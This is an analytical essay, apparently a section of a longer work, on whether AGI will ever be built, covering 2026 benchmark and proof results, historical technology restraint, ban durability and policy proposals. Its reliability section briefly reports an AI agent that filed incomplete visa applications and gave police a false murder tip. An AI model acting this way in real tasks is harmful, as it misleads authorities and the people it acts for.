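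Enhanced people would still have to design AGI, copy a brain or run a search, so enhancement isn't a fully separate route. It gives those methods another chance after ordinary people have failed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people ever become much cleverer, and a 30% chance that they would then succeed where we couldn't. Enhancement would then lead to success in 18% of the cases where we would otherwise fail. This adds less than three percentage points for an optimist who already thinks there is an 85% chance that we could find a way to build AGI, and almost eleven for a pessimist who puts that chance at 40%. But the 30% should depend on why the pessimist expects us to fail. If the reason is that human minds are too limited, 30% may be too low, but if Landgrebe and Smith are right about complex systems, the figure should be close to zero because cleverer people would fail too.

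## Do the AI systems of 2026 already settle the question?

Some leaders of the AI industry say that AGI already exists. OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended his briefing for journalists with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

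Neither of them defined AGI or gave a test for it, as the AGI Society (2026) points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Hanna and Bender (2025) had already argued in *The Myth of AGI* that people define the term to suit their business. The claims are weak evidence by themselves, so it makes more sense to look at what the systems can do.

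### Astra's test results

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. In Turing's imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the coffee test, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The AGI Society found no generally accepted test for AGI, and nobody has tried Astra on some of the proposed ones. Astra's results on four of the tests it has taken show that its abilities are uneven.

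| Test | What it measures | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the setup |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving research-level mathematics problems with checkable answers | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using ordinary computer programs to complete tasks | 72.6% |
| AutomationBench | Carrying out office workflows across several business applications | 41.4% |

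In ARC-AGI-3, players have to discover what their actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the setups behind the two scores. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The higher score is more relevant to AGI, because an AGI can be a whole system rather than a model alone, and because people also remember their own reasoning between moves. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one that counts, which is reasonable for comparing models from different companies.

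In the setup that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, but it cost much more than human players did. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, while Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000. At the rates paid to people, that would cover more than a thousand games, far more than the test contains.

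ARC Prize said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of real life. Other models have since caught up. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, the best score in July 2026 was 30%. By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, and models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%. Better setups may explain some of this rise.

Astra's results on office work are less impressive. It takes about 40 minutes on each OSWorld task, by OpenAI's own estimate, and it fails more than a quarter of them and nearly six in ten AutomationBench tasks. Without scores for skilled office workers on the same tasks, we can't be sure how far behind it is, but a human assistant who failed this often probably wouldn't keep the job. AGI as defined here has to do virtually every cognitive task as well as skilled people, so it has probably not arrived.

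### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics is where AI has come closest to outdoing the best people. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped check it.

On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds more results. It had given a model about 4,000 open problems and reported progress on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI listed 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of the problems the model tried. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs by the time Leech and colleagues wrote.

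Three weeks later, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It also announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Many computer scientists had relied on this hypothesis, which says that the time needed to tell whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together grows exponentially in the worst case. Its failure doesn't refute the weaker assumption behind van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, but it shows that a widely used assumption about which problems are hard can be wrong.

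Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. It limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a simple estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

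The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified the proof the next day after confirming four things:

1. Lean's main library states the hypothesis correctly.
2. Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in the library.
4. Several independently written proof checkers accept the proof.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that somebody at dinner the night before asked whether it would take AI several more years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

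### Did the machine do it alone?

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argued that the proof did not mean AGI had arrived, because an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. Alpöge's own account supports this. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

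Marcus is right that Claude didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis by itself. But AGI only has to match skilled people, and no mathematician had proved it alone in 167 years. A better reason to doubt that the proof shows AGI is that it shows very little about how well Claude can do other kinds of work, such as law.

Marcus has also helped to propose a broader test. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who is more optimistic about AI progress, gave Marcus odds of ten to one. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks fall into three groups:

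- **Four for ordinary adults:** follow a new film, understand a new novel, write short biographies without making things up, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Two for experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **Four for the very best people:** write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays, make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

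On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The autumn's results suggest that AI is at least close to succeeding at translating proofs, though the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas. Because Alpöge provided guidance, the Riemann proof probably doesn't count as a discovery made "with little or no human involvement".

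Failing this test wouldn't show that AGI is absent. Only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts, so a system needs at least two from the hardest group to reach eight. That group includes writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, which most professional novelists never do. A machine could do every ordinary desk job as well as the people who do it now and still fail the test, in which case Brundage would lose his bet.

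Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and so does the definition of AGI used here. Landgrebe and Smith would object that this separation is artificial. Their 2026 paper argues that people's cognitive abilities rest on practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness, and that nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it. Human thinking may depend on practical intelligence, but a system that has never handled a physical object can now do research mathematics, so at least some advanced thinking doesn't require it.

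### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also doubt that rising test scores show rising intelligence. AI developers train models on much of the internet, which may include the test questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a newer test with unpublished code, leading models at first scored only about 23%, though Landgrebe and Smith accept that its problems were also harder.

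They connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a company earns praise and investment for a high score, it will train its models for the test, and the score may rise much faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Companies also report many of the scores themselves. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again.

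Bad tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI examined 138 of the SWE-bench problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Contamination is less of a worry for ARC-AGI because ARC Prize reports top scores only on unpublished tasks (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that a flawed benchmark doesn't show that a model lacks the ability it is meant to test.

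Newly proved theorems almost completely avoid contamination. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude can't have memorised one. Goodhart's law is of little concern too, because a correct proof of the right statement is exactly what mathematicians wanted. The remaining risk is that a proof in Lean establishes something slightly different from the original problem. Experts ruled this out for the Riemann hypothesis, but when Leech and colleagues wrote in October, nobody had yet done so for the results OpenAI released that month.

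The theorems also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, made in October 2026, that machines would fail when dealing with sequences of text that their training data didn't contain. Six weeks later, Claude had helped to produce 17 million lines of new and correct mathematics.

They could reply that mathematics has explicit rules and life mostly doesn't, and this part of their criticism still holds. Mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can reject a wrong proof immediately and a model can keep trying until it succeeds. A decision to settle a lawsuit or close a factory can't be checked as quickly or with as much certainty. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics long before it is a competent manager.

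### Reliability

The complaint that AI systems are unreliable also still holds. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications on a real government website and given the police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder. *The Wire* also mentions a study in which coding agents helped programmers write more code but not finish more software, because people still had to review all the code. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't.

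Small error rates matter a great deal in long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 95%. People make mistakes too, but often notice and correct them in time to prevent any harm.

The unreliability of current AI systems is a good reason to deny that AGI exists now, but a poor reason to think it never will. Engineers have made aircraft and many other unreliable machines dependable, and nobody has identified a law of nature that would stop them from doing the same with AI.

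### Tasks that machines were never supposed to do

People have often said that machines would never do some particular thing. In 1950 Turing listed several such claims, including that machines would never learn from experience, use words properly or do "something really new". Machines now do all three, at least in the sense that matters for performance, and a proof that no person had found counts as really new. Bender and Koller's example, adding three and five, was within machines' abilities a few months later. ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines to learn its games, until Astra did better than the median player.

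These failures are a reason to distrust the next claim of this kind, but they don't show that AI will eventually do every task. We tend to remember the predictions that failed most embarrassingly. Some claims, such as Searle's that a computer running a program understands nothing, don't name a task, so no achievement could refute them.

A task can also turn out to need less general intelligence than people thought. Many people once believed that a machine that could beat the world chess champion would have to be intelligent in other ways too. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. Proving theorems might be another example, though Claude can also write essays and computer programs, so it is much less narrow than Deep Blue.

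### How much should a sceptic change their mind?

Under some lenient definitions, AGI already exists. Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued this in 2023, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Anyone who accepts their definition should put the probability that AGI will ever be developed at 100%.

Under the stricter definition used here, the systems of 2026 still fall short mostly on reliability, cost and open-ended work. If fixing these took another 300 years, that would be only 6% of a 5,000-year future. But nobody can measure how much work remains, and it may require something engineers don't know how to supply. Ben Goertzel told Musser in September that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

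Bayes' theorem shows how far the systems of 2026 should move someone who doubted that AGI was attainable. Suppose that in 2019 a sceptic gave a 20% chance that AGI was unattainable, meaning that people could never find a way to build it however hard they tried. Half of that 20% came from the idea that machines can't go beyond their training data, and the other half from the idea that they can master subjects with checkable answers but not open-ended work.

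The sceptic now has to estimate how likely systems like today's were to exist by 2026 under each hypothesis. That probability shouldn't be very high even if AGI is attainable, because progress could easily have taken centuries. In the table, the third column of figures is the product of the first two, and the last column is each product divided by their total of 26.1%.

| Hypothesis | Belief in 2019 | Chance of such systems by 2026 | Product | Belief now |
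| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI is attainable | 80% | 30% | 24% | 92% |
| Machines can't go beyond their training data | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Machines can't master open-ended work | 10% | 20% | 2% | 7.7% |

The sceptic's probability that AGI is unattainable should fall from 20% to about 8%. Nearly all of the remaining doubt is about open-ended work, so further mathematical proofs would hardly reduce it, while a machine that ran a company well for ten years would reduce it much more.

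The result depends on the sceptic's reasons. If their entire 20% came from doubts about open-ended work, the same figures would lower it only to about 14%. If they had thought such systems equally likely whether or not AGI was attainable, they shouldn't change their estimate at all.

Someone who formed their 20% after seeing Astra has already taken most of this evidence into account, and adjusting for it again would count it twice. The sceptic also should not make a separate adjustment for every benchmark, because the same improvements in a model raise many of its scores. If nine results each seemed half as likely in a world where AGI is unattainable as in one where it is attainable, treating them as independent would multiply the odds against the first world by 512, which is far too much.

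If the sceptic also thinks there is a 90% chance that people would build AGI if they could, their probability that AGI will eventually be built rises from 72% to about 83%. Certainty that AGI is attainable would raise it only to 90%.

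## Could a lasting civilisation be able to build AGI and never do it?

Yes, it could, but only if something stopped it for thousands of years. The sceptic in the last example gave people a 90% chance of building AGI if they could, which leaves 10% for futures in which they lose interest, give up research or forbid it. Any of these could easily last fifty years, but it is harder to see what would make one last five thousand.

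### The Technological Completion Conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Getting machines to do people's cognitive work is surely an important capability. So if the conjecture is true, research continues, and AGI is possible, then somebody will build it.

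Bostrom's reason is that progress in one area makes progress in other areas easier. Funders might neglect a technology for centuries, but better instruments and theories could make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Economic growth has a similar effect. At 2% a year, the world economy becomes about 20,000 times as large in 500 years, so a project that would use all of the world's output today would use 0.005% of the world's output then.

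Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capabilities might be too hard to achieve however long people try, and AGI might be one of them. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues. The conjecture could also be true but irrelevant if research stops.

A broader version, in EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, covers every capability that the laws of physics allow, and is almost certainly false. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that people pursue hardly any of the technologies they could. For example, she says nobody feels much pressure to build a machine that spreads caviar on roads.

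Useful inventions can also take a very long time to appear. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas notes that people had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a simple device that let weavers work much faster, appeared in 1733. That delay is as long as the whole future considered here. But hardly anyone in the ancient world did research for a living, whereas thousands of people are now paid to work towards AGI. The conjecture is much more plausible for a technology that people are already trying to develop.

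### If progress stops

Bostrom considers a plateau, in which technology improves for a while and then levels off for good. He thinks a plateau at today's level is implausible, because progress would have to end during a period of exceptionally fast change. For a plateau at a higher level, the remaining technologies would have to be enormously complex systems that fail if any part is wrong, and that nobody could build by trial and error or test in pieces. If they only required a long series of steps that people could manage one at a time, progress would take longer but wouldn't stop.

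Bostrom adds that this would have to be true of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, because any one of them could transform human life. For a plateau below AGI, it would have to be true only of AI. But engineers already build AI largely by trial and error, so AI is a poor example of a technology that allows no mistakes.

A plateau prevents AGI only if it begins before people can build AGI, so the longer AGI takes to develop, the more likely a plateau is to prevent it. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each decade that research ends permanently. The chance that it ends before AGI can be built is about 5% if AGI needs another 50 years of work, and about 26% if it needs another 300.

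Bostrom also considers recurrent collapse, in which advanced civilisations keep falling and people keep rebuilding them. The cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation without killing everyone, and no civilisation could ever learn to prevent it. Bostrom thinks this cycle would be hard to sustain over long periods. Every collapse so far has been local, and other societies have carried on.

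The assumption that civilisation lasts excludes a permanent collapse, but repeated temporary ones could still waste most of the time. If each cycle of collapse and recovery took 500 years and had a 20% chance of producing AGI, the total chance after ten cycles would be about 89%. With unlimited time, the cycle is certain to end unless the chance of escaping it shrinks towards zero quickly enough. That might happen if each civilisation used up the most easily mined fuel and metal, leaving the next one worse off.

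### Who would pay for AGI?

The second half of AI Impacts' argument is about the incentives to build AI that is better than people at some tasks and at least as good at virtually all others. AI Impacts thinks such AI would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, unless it was only slightly better than people. Income from work makes up roughly half of world output, or more than $50 trillion a year, though some of that pays for physical work.

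A machine that barely met the definition of AGI would be worth much less. If an artificial accountant does the same work as a human one at the same price, an employer has little reason to switch. The incentive to build AGI comes mostly from what developers expect to follow, such as cheaper copies and machines that work faster than people.

A technology can also be worth little to the people who could build it, even if it is worth trillions to the world. AI Impacts thinks AI developers would keep a substantial share of the value, as sellers of commercial software do. But it admits that social or legal penalties could cancel the incentive, and it calls this step "relatively uncertain". Few engineers would build AGI if they expected to go to prison for it. But for AGI never to arrive, the penalties would have to outweigh the rewards for everyone capable of building it, including governments,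 which write their own laws.

Narrower machines could also reduce the incentive to build AGI. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build tools instead of AI that combines generality, autonomy and high capability. Carlsmith suspects that people would lose more of the benefits than the proposal's supporters hope. Building only tools might not prevent AGI either, because AGI can be a set of systems. A civilisation with a separate tool for virtually every cognitive job would have AGI, unless the tools always needed skilled people to direct them.

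### What people have held back

People sometimes turn down valuable technologies. Grace lists many examples, including human cloning, nuclear energy and biological weapons, and concludes that economic forces are weaker than people usually think. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

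The table shows how long some of these restraints have lasted. Some of the dates come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, and the Japanese example from Maas.

| Technology | Who held back | For how long | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human cloning | Everyone, as far as anyone knows | 30 years since the birth of Dolly the sheep | None known |
| Births from edited embryos | Everyone until 2018 | About 6 years after scientists first edited human cells with CRISPR | He Jiankui's experiment in China |
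| Biological weapons | Members of the 1972 treaty | 51 years since the treaty took effect | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Nuclear power | Some countries, such as Italy | 39 years since Italy's referendum | France and many others |
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet on purpose) | Governments and most scientists | 52 years since the first proposal | Research grew quickly after 2006 |
| Firearms | Japan | About 250 years | The rest of the world |

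Even Japan's restraint on guns, which historians think was far from a complete ban, lasted only about 250 years, a twentieth of five thousand years. It also depended on isolation. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, Japan bought and made modern guns.

Some refusals are much older. AI Impacts' list includes dietary restrictions, and many Jews have avoided pork for more than two thousand years, but their neighbours went on eating it. The refusal to clone people has been nearly universal but is only decades old. A refusal would have to be both universal and very long-lasting to prevent AGI, and none of these examples is both.

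Restraint by some groups makes little difference to whether AGI is ever built, because only one group has to succeed. Maas says that countries considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Abandoning them probably made the world safer, but it didn't stop other countries from building nuclear weapons.

The examples may also involve weaker temptations than AGI would. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reviews case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The benefits to society were huge, but much of the value of nuclear power, for example, is cleaner air for everyone, which a power company can't sell. Korzekwa's biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation is the uncertainty about who stood to gain. He expects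 AI companies to capture more of the value they create than reactor builders could.

AI is also harder to police. Korzekwa notes that a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine, whereas anyone can recognise a half-built nuclear power station. Maas adds that countries found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to develop and gave them nothing to sell along the way. AI companies, by contrast, already sell systems short of AGI to hundreds of millions of people.

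Maas gives a good reason to think that restraint is more common than it looks. We remember the weapons people built, while the designs they rejected often survive only in archives. Historians may also assume that a cancelled project would never have worked. This should make us more willing to believe that people can refuse a technology, but even a forgotten weapon that someone rejected in 1960 has been refused for only 66 years.

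### How long could a ban last?

Suppose the whole world bans AGI, and let p be the chance each year that the ban fails and somebody builds AGI as a result. If p stays the same, the chance that the ban survives T years is

(1 − p)^T

| Yearly chance of failure | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 5,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
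| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

A ban with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year would seem very secure to the people living under it, since it would probably outlast them and their grandchildren. But it has less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly chance of failing would have to be about 1 in 7,200.

That standard is hard to meet when many countries could break the ban. If 50 countries could build AGI, and each had a separate 0.01% chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 0.5% a year. The ban would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 years.

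A world government would reduce the number of possible defectors, but it would still have to keep choosing to ban AGI. If a new leader took office every 20 years, there would be 250 of them in 5,000 years. If each had a 1% chance of lifting the ban and letting someone build AGI, the ban would have an 8% chance of surviving them all.

All this assumes that the yearly risk doesn't fall over time, but it would fall if a ban became more entrenched. Over such a long period, the trend in the risk matters more than its starting level. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the ban has about an 87% chance of lasting forever, because nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries. If the risk starts at only 0.01% a year but doubles every century, the ban has about a 64% chance of surviving 500 years and less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 1,000.

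### Would a ban get stronger or weaker?

A ban could get stronger because people forget skills they no longer practise. Korzekwa describes something like this with nuclear power. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition made it harder to build reactors in the United States, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. High costs then gave companies less reason to want more reactors. After three centuries without AI research, a country might have no experts, no specialised chips and nobody lobbying to lift the ban.

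Fear could also make a ban partly self-enforcing. Carlsmith gives an example in which the chance that everyone dies is 50% if your country builds superhuman AI first, 60% if a rival country does, and eventually 10% if neither rushes. If your rival is racing, you have good reason to race too. But if your rival is holding back, racing would raise your risk of death from 10% to 50%, so you may prefer to hold back as well, without being forced to.

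This works only while both countries believe the figures. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary will race no matter what the other side does. Someone might also discover how to make AI safe, which would remove the reason for the ban. Carlsmith's example also doesn't describe a permanent refusal. The countries that hold back face a 10% risk because they still build the AI, only more slowly.

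A ban would probably get weaker over time. If computers keep getting cheaper, a small company and later a hobbyist might be able to do what only a rich country can do now. Neuroscientists might learn how brains work while looking for treatments for dementia. To stop this, a government would have to restrict much of computing and neuroscience as well as AI, and give up many of their benefits. Carlsmith thinks it would be difficult to sustain a ban even for several decades, because many groups could develop AI, new leaders might withdraw from the agreement, and inspectors would struggle to verify that nobody was working on better algorithms.

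Bostrom asks how a refusal to develop technology could arise, spread to every country and underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years. He also asks whether the means of enforcing it would themselves transform human life. He suggests that stagnation might last, for example, under a very stable political system that chooses to keep things as they are and has far greater powers of surveillance than governments have today.

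Enforcing a permanent ban on AGI by watching billions of people for signs of secret research would take either an enormous police force or machines that can understand conversations, read code and investigate suspects. Machines that did this as well as human detectives could already do much of what AGI could, and the government would have to stop its own engineers from improving them. Simpler machines might be enough, particularly if making advanced chips still required huge factories that inspectors could find. A permanent ban is therefore possible, though it probably requires a world with less freedom and less technical progress than ours.

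If there is a 20% chance that an effective worldwide ban takes hold before AGI exists, and a 25% chance that such a ban would become permanent, the probability that people able to build AGI ever do so falls by five percentage points. Bans that fail after a few centuries hardly affect this probability.

### The proposals of late 2026

In November 2026 the heads of leading AI companies and the British government called for limits on AI, but none of them proposed giving up AGI.

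Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recommends laws that would require risk assessments and audits, put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). But Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, though that wouldn't bind its competitors.

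In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but they also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Since the proposal limits how far AI may surpass people, it would probably allow AGI, which only has to match them.

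The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on an AI accord called the Manchester Compact in 2027, when Britain holds the group's presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that under the compact, people would have to be able to intervene in AI systems, developers would report incidents, and outsiders would check that the systems were safe. A machine that people can overrule or switch off can still be AGI, so the compact wouldn't prevent AGI either.

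Some researchers want to go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that reducing the risks to a very low level will take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. He favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China. This is also a plan for delay. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

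Grace complains that people treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. She is right that a few years could matter enormously, since researchers might use them to prevent a catastrophe. But such a delay has much less effect on whether AGI is ever built, since even a fifty-year pause would take up only 1% of a 5,000-year future.

A delay could become permanent if the condition for ending it were impossible to meet. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. If every country insisted on such a proof and nobody ever found one, people would never build those systems. Whether this ruled out AGI would depend on how powerful a system had to be before the countries required proof.

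They would be under pressure to relax the rule, though, because waiting has downsides too. Carlsmith points out that about 0.75% of people die each year, and some of them might have lived much longer with safe superintelligence. He also uses an illustrative figure of 0.1% a year for the risk that something other than AI destroys civilisation, which would compound to about 63% over a thousand years. We assume that civilisation survives, but the people deciding whether to keep the ban wouldn't know that it would.

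### Is AGI inevitable?

Many people object to calling any technology inevitable. Hanna and Bender argue that technology executives and investors present AGI as inevitable to attract money and avoid accountability, and that promises of AGI help motivate limits on regulation. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls the inevitability argument misleading and an example of technological determinism, the view that technology develops regardless of what people decide.

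They are right that AGI won't build itself. The chance that people build it if they can depends entirely on their choices, which could change, and an 85% or 95% chance is not certainty. But a high estimate doesn't require determinism. We can be confident that somebody will climb Everest next year, although every climber is free to stay at home, because so many people want to climb it and nobody can stop them all.

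The critics are also right that predictions can affect what happens. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". In Carlsmith's example, a country that expects its rival to race will race too, so believing that nobody can stop AI may help make that true. A widespread belief that a ban could work would make a ban easier to agree on. It would do less to keep the ban in force for five thousand years, because later generations would have to share the belief.

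## What do statistical rules and expert surveys say about "never"?

Simple statistical rules can be used to estimate the probability of AGI from how long people have been trying to build it, without any knowledge of neurons, chips or treaties. These rules imply that AGI will very probably be developed eventually, and most experts who have answered surveys on the question agree. But both kinds of evidence are weaker than they look, because some of the rules and surveys don't allow the answer "never".

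### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. The share of days on which it rose is 100% even after two days, which is too confident an estimate. Laplace assumed instead that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance p of rising each day, and that at the start every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then

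(N + 1)/(N + 2)

or 75% after two days. This is the share we would get if we had seen one extra day with a sunrise and one without.

AGI research began in 1956, so if AGI doesn't exist yet, 2026 is the seventieth year without success. Laplace's rule then gives a 1 in 72 chance of success next year and about a 99% chance within 5,000 years.

That 99% isn't worth much. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson points out that the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The answer also depends on how we divide time, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

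People often use a rough version of Laplace's rule, that whatever has lasted X years will probably last about another X. Davidson's shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* gives the counterexample of a building that has been standing for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down in another month, because we know that buildings usually last much longer. Laplace's rule also leaves out our knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

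### How hard did AGI look at the start?

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. If this is 1/m, the chance of success in the next year after n failures is

1/(m + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where m = 2. Someone who expected from the start that AGI would take centuries might set m = 300, and 70 years without it would then lower their estimate of the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370.

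To choose m, Davidson used four reference classes, or groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some way.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative Davidson finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transform work and society | At most 1/130 | Somewhat |
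| Other high-impact technologies that scientists were working on in 2020 | At most 1/100 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

Science has often achieved ambitious goals within decades. In 1930 physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force, but by 1951 engineers had built a nuclear power plant. Davidson lists 11 successes of this kind, with a median time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, and the cautious estimate is meant to correct for this.

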